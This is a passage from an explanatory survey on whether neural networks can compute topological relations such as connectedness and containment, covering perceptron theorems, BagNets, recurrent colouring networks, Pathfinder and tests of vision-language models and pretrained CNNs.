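Minsky and Papert later improved this bound, showing that the order of connectedness on an n × n grid grows at least in proportion to n, as Mycielski (1972) reports in *Book Reviews*. Their book gives the example of a 100 × 100 grid whose opposite edges are joined, where a perceptron for connectedness needs tests that each depend on many hundreds of pixels. On any one grid, a perceptron could still have a separate test for every connected figure, as Wang (2000) points out in *On Connectedness*, but the number of such figures grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

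### Pieces minus holes

One topological quantity does come out of local counting. The Euler number of a figure is its number of pieces minus its number of holes. If ink pixels connect through 4-neighbours and white pixels through 8-neighbours, it equals:

ink pixels − adjacent pairs of ink pixels + filled 2 × 2 blocks

If the ink pixels start as separate pieces and we link adjacent pairs one at a time, each link either merges two pieces or closes a loop, which creates a hole. Either way, the number of pieces minus the number of holes falls by one. Four pixels in a 2 × 2 block form a loop that encloses no empty space, so each filled block removes one false hole and adds one back to the difference.

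The ring in the table below is one pixel thick and runs around the edge of a 5 × 5 square:

| Figure | Pixels | Pairs | Blocks | Euler number | Pieces | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid 3 × 3 square | 9 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring with a dot in the middle | 17 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ring with a separate dot outside | 17 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Drawing 1 or 4 | 29 | 28 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
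| Drawing 2 or 3 | 29 | 28 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Euler number is the same whether the dot is inside or outside the ring, so it doesn't show whether the ring contains the dot. It also doesn't distinguish the connected drawings from the disconnected ones.

A single convolutional layer with four filters can count the local patterns needed to compute the Euler number. One filter copies each pixel, two detect horizontal and vertical pairs (each with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1), and the fourth detects filled blocks (four weights of 1 and a bias of −3). Averaging each filter's output over the image and combining the averages with weights 1, −1, −1 and 1 gives the Euler number divided by the number of pixels.

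The formula for the Euler number changes if ink pixels connect through 8-neighbours, which include diagonals, so *Symmetry and the salience of textures* (2019) lists two Euler numbers for black-and-white textures. The smallest ring, four ink pixels around one white pixel, has an Euler number of 4 with 4-neighbours (four pieces, no hole) and 0 with 8-neighbours (one piece, one hole).

The theorem states that, apart from telling a blank image from a non-blank one, the only topological properties of bounded order are functions of the Euler number. Mycielski credits it to Michael Paterson. "The Euler number is above 3" needs tests of at most four pixels, because the largest pattern to count is a 2 × 2 block. "The Euler number is exactly 1" also has bounded order. The machine can check that the squared difference from 1 is below ½, and squaring the count multiplies pairs of patterns, so the tests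 need at most eight pixels. Those eight pixels can be far apart, so a diameter-limited machine can't use this method. Not every function of the Euler number has bounded order. "The Euler number is even" does not, because the accepted values form more and more separate intervals as the grid grows.

*Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics via Knowledge-Guided Learning* (2026) compares two ways of estimating the number of separate pieces in rainfall maps. A local formula for the Euler number did badly because it subtracts the number of holes from the number of pieces, and rainfall areas contain many holes. A neural network trained on exact piece counts did much better.

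### Counting patches and then computing anything

Vilfan (1972), in *The Complexity of Finite Functions*, showed that a machine whose evidence consists of patch counts can't recognise connectedness, even if it can do more with them than compare one sum with a threshold. The machine slides a small square window over the image, counts how often each pattern of ink and white occurs, and may then run any computation on the counts. Among topological properties, it can still recognise only functions of the Euler number.

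Drawings 1 and 2 illustrate the proof for a 2 × 2 window. Moving the left join down one gap moves the patterns around it without adding or removing any, so both drawings give the same counts, although only drawing 2 is connected. Enlarging both drawings by a factor of k gives matching counts for windows up to k + 1 pixels wide.

To prove the full theorem, Vilfan turned every figure into a standard one without changing the machine's answer. Stretching a figure cannot change the answer if the property is topological, so the first step is to stretch it until no window contains both a piece and the wall of the hole around it. Moving the piece out of the hole then leaves every count unchanged. A piece and a hole can also cancel, as they do between drawing 1 (two pieces, one hole) and drawing 2 (one piece, no hole). The final figure has either only solid pieces or one piece with holes, and the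 Euler number alone determines which form it takes and how many pieces or holes it has.

The argument about the dot also holds for coloured images. If the ring is black, the dot is red, and the two are far enough apart, every window that contains the dot shows only a red dot on white. The patch counts are then the same whether the dot is inside or outside the ring.

This result applies to a network with many layers if the units in its last feature maps have small receptive fields and it pools each map over the whole image. With stride 1 and figures well away from the border, the pooled values depend only on the patch counts, so layers after the pooling can't recover whether the dot is in the ring, however many there are. As with left and right, the network has to encode the relation before global pooling.

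Letting a pixel's weight depend on its position makes a great difference. Vilfan reports an observation by the computer scientist Albert Meyer that if the pixels have weights of, say, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every image has a different sum. A machine that can accept any chosen set of sums, rather than only those above a threshold, can then recognise any property with tests of one pixel each. It would in effect be looking the image up in a list, which is infeasible for images of a realistic size.

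### Machines outside the theorems

A deep network with a large receptive field can avoid the assumption behind the four-drawing proof. Connectedness in those drawings is an exclusive-or, because the figure is in one piece if exactly one of the two joins is in the lower gap. One hidden unit that receives signals from both ends can detect a lower join on the left with an upper join on the right, and a second can detect the reverse. Adding their outputs gives the right answer for all four drawings.

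Minsky and Papert suspected that extra layers would not help much with connectedness in general. In their 1967 paper, they conjectured that a machine with one hidden layer of threshold units would need nearly as many units as there are closed curves on the grid. Abelson showed in *Computational Geometry of Linear Threshold Functions* that a machine cannot recognise any topological invariant if its answer depends on a fixed number of units, each of which compares a weighted sum of pixels with a threshold. This result does not cover machines whose number of units or layers grows with the image. Villalobos and colleagues showed that practical deep and recurrent networks can solve the containment problem exactly for any curve.

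A machine that works in sequence can easily test connectedness. Minsky and Papert's 1967 procedure scans the image in order, and whenever it passes from white into ink, it follows the edge of that ink region. If it reaches a point earlier in the scan, the region belongs to the piece it has already found. If it returns to its starting point without reaching an earlier point, it has found a second piece. The procedure stores only two positions at a time, which takes fewer than 30 bits for a 100 × 100 image.

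Wang's solution was a recurrent network with one oscillator per pixel. The oscillators of neighbouring ink pixels synchronise, while a shared inhibitor pushes those of separate pieces out of step. The number of pieces equals the number of times the inhibitor switches on in each cycle. In a 30 × 30 simulation, the network counted one piece in a drawing of a cup and three in the word "cup". Each connection between oscillators is local, but repeated updates carry information across the whole figure.

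### BagNets and what photographs require

Some modern image classifiers work by adding up evidence from small patches. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a family of them called BagNets. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. This limited each unit in the last feature map to a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. The network computes 2,048 features for each patch and uses them to give the patch a score for each class. It averages these scores over all patches and picks the class with the highest average.

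A BagNet is therefore a diameter-limited perceptron with graded evidence in place of 1s and 0s. It chooses between two classes by checking whether the difference between two sums is above zero, so the four-drawing proof applies. The network can still recognise a small ring with a dot in it if both fit into one patch, but it cannot recognise wider relations. Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

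Accuracy was still high. With 17-pixel patches, the correct ImageNet class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 80.5% of images, which matched AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%. The patches with the most evidence suggest why small patches can be enough. The network often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to photograph the fish while holding it up.

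These results show that small patches contain enough information to label most ImageNet photographs. Training on those labels therefore does little to make a network compute relations between distant parts of an image. But a network with a wider receptive field might compute them anyway, so Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with several standard networks.

Brendel and Bethge tested whether image parts interact, meaning that their joint effect on a class score differs from the sum of their separate effects. They replaced patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate changes in the score add up exactly to the joint change if the patches are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this for parts more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks showed stronger interactions. An interaction isn't necessarily a spatial relation. For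 example, a network whose score levels off after it has detected one wheel will respond less to a second wheel, wherever that wheel is.

VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when an algorithm scrambled the images but roughly preserved their local features, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. This is good evidence that VGG-16 relies little on the overall arrangement of a photograph. The evidence doesn't extend to ResNets and DenseNets (another family of deep networks), for which the scrambling algorithm does not work.

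Another experiment masked the 100 small patches that a BagNet rated as most important for the class. When the 33-pixel BagNet chose the patches, the average probability of the leading class fell to 0.19 in VGG-16 and 0.29 in ResNet-50. The best of four attribution methods applied to ResNet-50 itself lowered it only to 0.38. So both networks depend on many of the same image parts as the BagNet, but this doesn't show that they combine those parts in the same way. A network that required the wheels to be below the frame would also lose confidence if the wheels disappeared.

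Brendel and Bethge recommend training networks on tasks they cannot solve with local features alone, and using BagNets to measure how well a network can do using only patches of a given size. The ring and the dot would make a suitable task if the dot were always more than 33 pixels from the ring and from the image border. The 33-pixel BagNet should then do no better than chance, so a network that did better would have to combine information over longer distances.

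## Containment: what networks can compute and what training finds

For a network with large receptive fields to tell whether a dot is inside a ring, some setting of its weights must solve the problem, and training must find that setting. Villalobos and colleagues studied both conditions with a simple task. Each image contains one closed black curve on a white background. The curve never crosses or touches itself and stays clear of the image border. The network has to label every white pixel as inside or outside the curve, with no colours, textures or familiar objects to help it.

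Their proofs that deep and recurrent networks can solve this task exactly work by showing that each kind can carry out a known algorithm.

### Counting crossings along a ray

Suppose we draw a straight line, or ray, from a pixel to the edge of the image. Each time the ray crosses the curve, it passes from inside to outside or back, and it always ends outside. The pixel is therefore inside if the number of crossings is odd and outside if it is even.

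The curve below is a box with a notch in its top side. Pixels a and c are inside the curve, and pixel b is in the notch, which is outside it.

```
     1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
1    . . . . . . . . .
2    . # # # . # # # .
3    . # a # b # . # .
4    . # c # # # . # .
5    . # . . . . . # .
6    . # # # # # # # .
7    . . . . . . . . .
```

A ray from a to the right crosses the curve in columns 4, 6 and 8, so a is inside. A ray from b crosses it in columns 6 and 8, so b is outside. The ray from c is harder, because it runs along the floor of the notch (columns 4 to 6) before it crosses column 8. It is inside the curve before and after the floor, so the floor must not count as a crossing. Villalobos and colleagues solve this by counting only the ink cells on the ray that also have ink directly below them. This amounts to moving the ray down half a pixel, where it can meet only vertical parts of the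 curve. The floor has white cells below it, so the count for c is 1, which is odd.

A convolutional network can do this for all pixels at once. The first layer adds each pixel to the one below it, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, which gives 1 only where both are ink. The next layers must add up these 1s from each pixel to the right edge of the image. A single layer could do that only with a filter as wide as the image, but dilated convolutions can do it with small filters. Each layer adds the value of one other cell to the right, at a distance of 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, so the number of cells in the sum doubles every time. These are the values for row 3:

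| Step | Columns 1 to 9 |
|---|---|
| Ink with ink below it | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| Add the cell 1 to the right | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| Add the cell 2 to the right | 2 2 2 2 2 2 1 1 0 |
| Add the cell 4 to the right | 4 4 3 3 2 2 1 1 0 |

The last line gives 3 for a (column 3) and 2 for b (column 5), as before. In general, a grid nine cells wide needs a fourth layer with a distance of 8, but here it would only add a zero. An image N pixels wide needs about log<sub>2</sub> N of these layers, so six are enough for 42 pixels.

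Two more layers separate odd counts from even ones. For each even number 2i from 0 up to N, three units measure how far the count exceeds 2i − ½, 2i and 2i + ½, and give 0 if it doesn't. The output adds them with weights of 2, −4 and 2. If the count is exactly 2i, only the unit with the lowest threshold is active, and it contributes 2 × ½ = 1. For any other whole-number count, the three contributions add to 0. The output is therefore 1 for even counts and 0 for odd ones. This takes about 3N/2 units per pixel, or 63 when N is 42.

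Weights built this way work only up to the chosen N. If a curve in a larger image produces a much higher even count, every contribution is 0 and the network wrongly labels the pixel as inside.

### Colouring from the border

The other algorithm works like the paint bucket in a drawing program. It begins by marking all border pixels as outside. In each round, the marks spread to neighbouring pixels, and the algorithm then removes any marks that have landed on the curve. When nothing changes any more, the white pixels without a mark are inside. On the curve with the notch, the marks start on the border pixels. The first round marks the pixel at the mouth of the notch (row 2, column 5), and the second marks pixel b just below it. The floor of the notch then stops the spread, so a, c and the other white pixels inside the curve never get a mark.

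A recurrent network applies the same weights again and again, using its previous output as part of its input, so it can do one round of colouring per step. In the simplest version, each pixel has one unit h, whose value is 1 if the pixel has a mark and 0 if it doesn't:

h<sub>new</sub> = σ(q × (sum of h over the pixel and its 4-neighbours − 5X − ½))

Here X is 1 on ink and 0 on white, and q is a large constant, such as 100. The function σ is close to 0 for large negative inputs and close to 1 for large positive ones. If a white pixel or one of its neighbours is marked, the inner bracket is at least ½, so the pixel is marked after this step. Otherwise the bracket is −½ and the pixel stays unmarked. On ink, the bracket is at most 5 − 5 − ½ = −½, so the curve is never marked and blocks the spread.

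Villalobos and colleagues' main proof uses a convolutional LSTM (ConvLSTM), a standard recurrent network that can multiply one signal by another. A single 3 × 3 filter with equal weights spreads each mark to its eight neighbouring pixels. The network then multiplies the result by a map that is 0 on ink and 1 on white, which erases any marks that landed on the curve.

Each step is local, but enough steps can carry a mark to any outside pixel. This always takes fewer than N² steps, and long winding corridors take the most. Unlike the weights for counting crossings, these weights work for images of any size, as long as the network runs for enough steps.

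### Accuracy within and across families of curves

To see what training finds, Villalobos and colleagues generated three families of curves in images of 42 × 42 pixels (an appendix gives 32 × 32 for Polar):

- **Polar** curves join randomly placed points around a centre with straight lines. The largest version has up to 24 points.
- **Spiral** curves outline a corridor that winds at random.
- **Digs** curves are rectangles with one to ten slots cut into them.

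Each family had 95,000 images for training, 5,000 for choosing the best settings and 10,000 for testing. The researchers trained several thousand networks per dataset with different settings. Most networks got nearly all pixels right, so the share of images with every pixel right is a more informative measure.

After training on Polar curves, three designs came very close to 100% on new Polar curves: a network with dilated convolutions, a two-layer ConvLSTM, and U-Net (a segmentation network first used on medical images). A one-layer ConvLSTM and a version of the ray-counting network with a filter as wide as the image did much worse. Both also did badly on their training images, even though both can represent an exact solution, so training must have failed to find the right weights.

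The failure on other families was severe but uneven, as the shares of fully correct images for one network show:

| Test curves | Trained on Polar | Trained on Spiral | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar | 99% | 56% | 99% |
| Spiral | 31% | 99% | 99% |
| Digs | 58% | 14% | 28% |

More varied training data did not reliably help. Adding Spiral curves to the Polar training set lowered this network's accuracy on Digs from 58% to 28%. Networks trained on Polar curves also failed on Polar curves with more corners than those in the training set.

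The dilated network's units suggest why. Some in the second layer responded most strongly to parallel lines close together, and one in the sixth responded to the empty space in the middle of a spiral. Neither kind of feature counts crossings. The two-layer ConvLSTM had learned something closer to colouring, but its marks spread from the curve in both directions, so it had not learned to block them.

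Pretraining on photographs did not solve the problem either. Villalobos and colleagues took DeepLabv3+, then a leading network for segmenting photographs, and retrained its last layer on Polar and Spiral curves. It got 36.58% of new images from those two families fully right, and 2.18% of the Digs images. This is a weak test of the design, because all the earlier layers kept the weights they had learned from photographs. But when they trained the whole network from scratch, it got no images fully right.

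### Training on small images

Villalobos and colleagues did find a way to train recurrent networks that generalise. The standard training method treats each step of a recurrent network as another layer and passes the error signal back through all of them. The more steps there are, the harder it is to tell from this signal how early steps affect the final answer. Training on small images reduces this problem because colouring them takes only a few steps, and the network can run for longer when it later gets a large image.

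They created a fourth family, Random Walk, whose curves follow a random path until it closes, and made versions in seven sizes from 8 × 8 to 42 × 42 pixels. They trained a two-layer ConvLSTM and a simpler recurrent network on these curves and tested both on the original Polar, Spiral and Digs images. The ConvLSTM did best when trained on 18 × 18 images, and the simpler network when trained on 14 × 14. At these training sizes, both networks got at least 80% of the test images in every family fully correct.

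The new curves alone do not explain the improvement, because the ConvLSTM trained on Random Walk curves at full size got fewer than 40% of the Spiral and Digs images right. With the image size fixed at its best value, both networks also stopped generalising when they ran for too many steps during training. Images can also be too small, because very small ones contain too few different curves.

The ConvLSTM's output after each step shows that it had learned to colour. The outside label spread inwards from the border and stopped at the curve. Nobody had programmed this routine or shown it to the network, which was trained only on the final labels.

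When Villalobos and colleagues supplied the correct result of every colouring step, the simpler network needed fewer than 1,000 examples to get right more than 99% of the images in every family. About 40% of training runs reached zero error on these steps, and whether a run did so depended on its random starting weights. The ConvLSTMs could not learn the single step. So a routine that is easy to write down can be hard to learn, and the difficulty depends on the network and on what the training examples contain.

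### Containment among other visual relations

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, compared containment with other relations using the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems in which a network must sort drawings of closed shapes into two classes according to a hidden rule. In one problem, the rule is whether a small shape is inside or outside a large one, while others concern touching, relative position, or whether two shapes are identical. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, with two to six convolutional layers, on a million images per problem.

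The networks learned many of the spatial problems well, and the choice of network made little difference. Accuracy was consistently lower on the same-different problems, and close to chance on some. Containment is a spatial relation, so it belongs to the easier group. But the test images came from the same generator as the training images, so the experiment corresponds to testing a network on new curves from a familiar family.

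The problems also use different kinds of drawings, which makes it hard to compare the relations themselves. The containment images always have one large and one small shape, while the images for one of the same-different problems have two shapes of equal size. Kim and colleagues therefore built a second test that uses the same images for two tasks: judging whether two small patterns are identical, and judging whether they are arranged horizontally or vertically. A four-layer network quickly reached almost 100% on the arrangement task in every condition. On the same-different task, more than half of its training runs never rose above chance when the images were wider than 60 pixels.

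Their explanation is that the network learns templates that subtract one part of the image from another. It would need a separate template for each relative position of the two patterns, and larger images allow more positions. When they fed the two patterns into the network as separate images, it learned to tell whether they were the same at every image size. They concluded that mechanisms such as attention and working memory, which single out objects one at a time, may be essential for abstract visual reasoning.

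Later results weaken that conclusion. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on SVRT. Even without feedback connections, it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems with only 28,000 images per problem. With 1,000 images, the same-different problems were still harder than the spatial ones. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) and *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) also argue that such networks can learn the relation.

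### Closed and open curves

A curve has an inside only if it is closed, so recognising closure is a natural first step towards recognising containment. Zhang, Watkins and Kenyon (2018), in *Can Deep Learning Learn the Principle of Closed Contour Detection?*, report that convolutional networks generalise to some extent but fail when the images vary too much. They argue that detecting closed contours requires lateral interactions, which are connections between units in the same layer.

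Funke and colleagues examined the task in more detail, using images with a main outline of three to nine straight segments, either closed or open, surrounded by shorter open lines. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet classified 99.95% of new images of this kind correctly, while people got 88.39% right in a related task. The network also worked on outlines with more segments and on curved outlines less than 100 pixels across. But its accuracy fell to about chance when the lines changed in thickness or colour. Neither change affects whether a curve is closed, so the network's method was not general.

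They then trained a BagNet, whose units have receptive fields only 33 pixels wide, and it still reached nearly 90% accuracy. Its heatmaps showed that it was using short segments with a loose end as a shortcut. These usually belonged to an open main outline, because every segment of the surrounding lines was at least 32 pixels long. The BagNet could therefore detect many open curves from one small patch, without following the curve.

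The ResNet-50 apparently relied on something else, because it still did well when the surrounding lines contained short segments, whereas the BagNet failed. The ResNet-50's method remains unknown, but it was neither a general test for closure nor the one shortcut that Funke and colleagues had identified.

### Pathfinder

In Pathfinder, another well-known test, a network has to decide whether two points lie on the same path. *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task. Each image contains two long dashed curves and several shorter ones as distractors. Two small circles mark the points, which are either both ends of one long curve or one end of each. The long curves consist of 6, 9 or 14 dashes, and there are a million images of 150 × 150 pixels for each length.

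The dashed curves in Pathfinder are not connected in the strict sense, since every dash is a separate piece. A network has to join the dashes by their spacing and direction, which are metric and directional cues. Pathfinder is therefore related to connectedness but does not test it directly.

Linsley and colleagues compared ordinary convolutional networks with one containing a horizontal gated recurrent unit (hGRU), a layer whose units repeatedly excite and inhibit others nearby. They modelled the layer on connections in the visual cortex. With only one such layer, the network was close to perfect at all three curve lengths. It needed four steps for 6 dashes, six for 9 and eight for 14, as expected if a signal spreads along the curve.

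Feedforward networks, which pass the signal through each layer once, did worse as the curves got longer. Those with a single feature-extraction layer were at chance on the 9-dash and 14-dash images. Of those with five such layers, only the version with the largest filters came close to solving the 14-dash images. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers failed, but one with 152 layers succeeded, using nearly 1,000 times as many weights as the hGRU network. Three segmentation networks, including U-Net, also succeeded, with 200 to 400 times as many weights as the hGRU network. Feedforward networks can therefore learn Pathfinder, but they do so inefficiently.

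### Transformers and state-space models on Pathfinder

Pathfinder later became a test for models that process long sequences. *Long Range Arena* (2020), a collection of such tests, shrinks the images to 32 × 32 pixels and lists the pixels row by row as a sequence of 1,024 numbers. A harder version, Path-X, uses 128 × 128 images. According to *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), the 32 × 32 version has 160,000 training images.

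Listing the pixels this way hides which ones are neighbours. A pixel and the one below it are 32 places apart in the sequence, and the model has to learn this from examples.

Transformers, in which every element of a sequence can draw on every other, initially did badly. State-space models, which are recurrent models whose internal state changes from one element to the next by a linear rule, did far better. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) suspected that the training procedure caused much of the difference. Before training each model on the task, they trained it to fill in hidden pixels in the same training images. This "self-pretraining" adds no new data.

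| Model | Training | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | from scratch | 71.4% | chance |
| Transformer | self-pretrained | 88.5% | 87.7% |
| Larger transformer | from scratch | 76.6% | 84.7% |
| Larger transformer | self-pretrained | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| S4, a state-space model | from scratch | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| S4, a state-space model | self-pretrained | 94.9% | 96.9% |

On Path-X, the larger transformer came within four percentage points of S4. Self-pretraining also helped S4 on larger images of 256 × 256 pixels, raising its accuracy from 67.8% to 87.1%. The improvement remained when Amos and colleagues gave training with and without self-pretraining the same amount of computing time.

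### Longer tasks than in training

The Pathfinder scores are for new images from the same generator as the training images, so they do not measure whether a model could follow a path longer than any in its training set. Success on longer paths would be good evidence that the model had learned a general method.

Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026), in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, tested this kind of generalisation with a counting task. Each image contains scattered switches, and the model must decide whether the number of pressed switches is odd or even. The last step of the ray-crossing algorithm makes the same decision about the number of crossings. The models trained on images with 2 to 10 switches and were tested on images with up to 20.

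At each step, their recurrent network received a small, sharp crop of the image and a wider, blurred one, then chose where to move next. It stayed accurate with more switches than in training and at other image sizes. The same kind of network, given the whole image in full detail, did about equally well within the training range but poorly beyond it. In a related task where the order of the switches matters, Madan and colleagues gave several kinds of model the same series of small crops. Only the nonlinear recurrent networks generalised to longer series; a transformer and two recent models with linear recurrence, Mamba and xLSTM, did not.

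This fits what Villalobos and colleagues found with containment, where a recurrent network learned a general method by repeating a small local step. But Madan and colleagues also gave their network a lot of guidance, training it to copy ideal routes across the image and supplying the correct reading of each switch along the way. On a task that requires no running count, finding a particular letter among distractors, a transformer that saw the whole image did much better than the network that saw local crops. *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) guides models in another way, training them to draw intermediate pictures while they work out whether two strings are connected or a maze has a solution.

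Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still had trouble following lines in 2026. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, asked six models to follow a wire and name the coloured dots along it. The wires were unbroken and never crossed, so the task tests connectedness more directly than Pathfinder does. Gemini 3 Flash got 76.7% of the sequences right, GPT-5.4 got 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 12.5%. Depending on the model, 40% to 54% of the errors were jumps to a neighbouring wire.

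In a second test, the models followed a single spiral of fixed length. As its turns moved closer together, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, while people's fell only from 100% to 98.6%. The spacing does not affect the spiral's topology, so a method based on connectedness should not depend on it so heavily. Doubling the image resolution did not help much.

Hong and colleagues also trained probes on the activity of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The probes always decoded the colour of the current dot. They decoded the colour of the next dot on the path 57.0% of the time when the path was alone and 36.6% when it had two neighbours. So the information needed to stay on the path was already weaker in the part of the model that processes the image. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a similar failure in curve tracing, where models guess the end of a curve from its start without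 following it.

### Training data or architecture

One objection to the negative results is that they reflect the training data rather than the design of the networks. If a shortcut works on every training image, a network can fit the data without learning a general method. Much of the evidence supports a broader objection, that the results reflect the training procedure as a whole. The designs that failed on new families of curves can represent exact solutions, and one of them, the two-layer ConvLSTM, generalised well after training on small images. Pretraining also removed most of the gap between transformers and state-space models on Pathfinder.

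Adding more data is a less convincing remedy. Training on two families of curves instead of one made some networks worse on a third family. The changes that helped most altered the task by shortening it, supplying intermediate answers or having the model fill in missing pixels first.

Architecture still affects which methods a network can learn easily. Funke and colleagues point out that any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a feedforward network with one layer per step. But the feedforward network would have to learn the colouring step separately in each layer, and its depth would limit how far the marks could spread. A recurrent network learns the step once and can repeat it as often as a larger image requires. Madan and colleagues' comparison also supports the view that architecture matters, because all the models received the same crops and only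 some generalised.

For containment, the two explanations are harder to separate, because Villalobos and colleagues trained only recurrent networks on small images. They left open whether any training would lead a feedforward network to count crossings.

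## What survives to the final layers of networks trained on photographs

The networks that learned containment trained on images where the correct answer depended on it. Training a network to name the objects in photographs favors learning a relation only where it helps tell one class from another. Information about relations could still reach the final layers, because early feature maps preserve most of an image's layout and many objects differ in how their parts fit together.

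Researchers have disagreed for years about how much shape information survives to the final layers. Kubilius and colleagues (2016) reported in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that networks trained on photographs could recognise some objects from shape alone, and that their internal activity matched the similarities people perceive between shapes. Others found that the networks respond to local pieces of contour and ignore the overall shape. Few of these experiments tested topological relations directly.

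### An odd-one-out test with four topology items

*Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts* (Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues, 2025) used a picture test that psychologists had designed for people without schooling in geometry. Each item has six images, five of which share a geometric or topological property that the sixth lacks. The test has 43 items, one per concept, in seven classes.

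Upadhyay and colleagues compared a network's internal activity across the six images to find which one it treated as the odd one out. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, one per unit. The cosine similarity of two such lists u and v is u·v / (|u| |v|), which equals 1 if the lists are proportional to each other. They took the image with the lowest average similarity to the other five as the network's choice. With six images, guessing would be right 16.67% of the time.

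The five networks had all trained on ImageNet. These are their scores at the final fully connected layer, for three of the classes and overall:

| Network | Topology (4 items) | Euclidean geometry (8 items) | Geometrical transformations (8 items) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| VGG-19 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 31.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 37.8% |
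| ResNet-18 | 25% | 75% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 28.9% |

Every network did better than chance overall, but no topology score differed significantly from chance. With only four topology items, the scores are compatible with both no sensitivity to topology and a fair amount of it. Someone who guesses gets at least one item right 52% of the time and at least two right 13% of the time. Three correct answers would be significant at the 5% level, but a network with a true accuracy of 50% would get at least three right only 31% of the time. The scores also show no clear trend with depth. ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 25%, 0%, 25%, 50% and 25%, so the best and worst differed by two items.

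Upadhyay and colleagues compare ResNet-18's 40% with 62.8% for children aged 3 to 6 and 90.7% for the Mundurucu, an indigenous people of the Amazon, but the human figures measure something different. They equal 27/43 and 39/43, the shares of concepts on which each group as a whole did better than chance. They can't be shares of correct answers, since the Mundurucu got only 84% right in their best class. The 40% is also slightly off, because ResNet-18's class scores add up to 16 correct out of 43, or 37%, and the overall figure seems to include two extra items. Comparing correct answers within a class is safer. ResNet-18 got 75% in Euclidean geometry, against 84% for the Mundurucu, and 12.5% in transformations, against their 35%.

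In ResNet-18, the odd image tended to stand out more in later layers for five of the seven classes, including topology. Metric properties showed no trend, and for transformations the odd image tended to stand out less. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute this decline to training networks on transformed copies of photographs, which teaches them to ignore the transformation.

A layer can encode the relation and still score low on this test, because cosine similarity takes every unit into account. If only a few units carry the relation and the six images also differ in other ways, those units have little effect on the score. A probe could learn to give them more weight.

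### Containment in pretrained networks

Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, trained networks to classify whether a red dot was inside or outside a closed curve. Each image also contained 22 open fragments, and guessing would score 50%. They started with versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50 already trained to classify photographs. In one experiment they retrained only AlexNet's last layer, which then acts as a probe on the 4,096 units below it. In the others they retrained every layer.

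| Test images | AlexNet, last layer retrained | AlexNet, all layers retrained | ResNet-50, all layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 51.0% | 74.0% | 99.8% |
| Curves of a more complex shape | not tested | 63% | 76.7% |
| Squares | not tested | 65% | 59.7% |
| Much larger curves | not tested | 57% | 60.0% |

The 51.0% is the most relevant figure for networks trained on photographs. It suggests that AlexNet's last hidden layer doesn't represent containment in a form that a simple classifier can read. But the probe had only 1,800 training images for its 4,096 inputs, which may be too few. In another task, with 16,000 training images, the same method reached 84.4%. Baker and colleagues didn't try the probe on ResNet-50, so the result covers only one old network.

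The other columns show what the networks could learn when all their weights could change. ResNet-50 repeated the pattern Villalobos and colleagues found. Its accuracy was near perfect on familiar curves and much lower on others. Each test with new curves used only 60 images, so a network that guessed would usually score between 37% and 63%. Neither network scored clearly above that range on the much larger curves.

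To see what AlexNet had learned, Baker and colleagues moved the dot to every position in two of the images. The network classified the dot as "inside" at nearly every position within the closed curve, but also across large areas outside it. When the curve was alone in the image, the network classified the dot as "inside" in three of the four corners. The researchers had suspected that its classifications depended on how close the dot was to a line, but the errors among the open fragments didn't fit that explanation either.

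Six students did the same task without being told the rule. They were close to perfect by the second 50 images and did equally well on all three new kinds of curve. People already know what "inside" means, so the students only had to discover that it was the rule.

The task on which the probe reached 84.4% shows why a successful probe also needs checking. Each image contained two polygons with three to five sides, and the network had to decide whether the one containing a dot had more sides than the other. With all layers retrained, AlexNet reached 99.7% and ResNet-50 reached 100%. When the polygons had twice as many sides, every version fell to 50% or 51%, and the fully retrained AlexNet always answered "more". Baker and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned the angles of the corners. A network could then answer "fewer" when the dot was next to a triangle's 60° corner and "more"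 when it was next to a pentagon's 108° corner. The new polygons had corners of 120° to 144°, so a network that associates wide corners with "more" would always give that answer.

### Relations between the parts of an object

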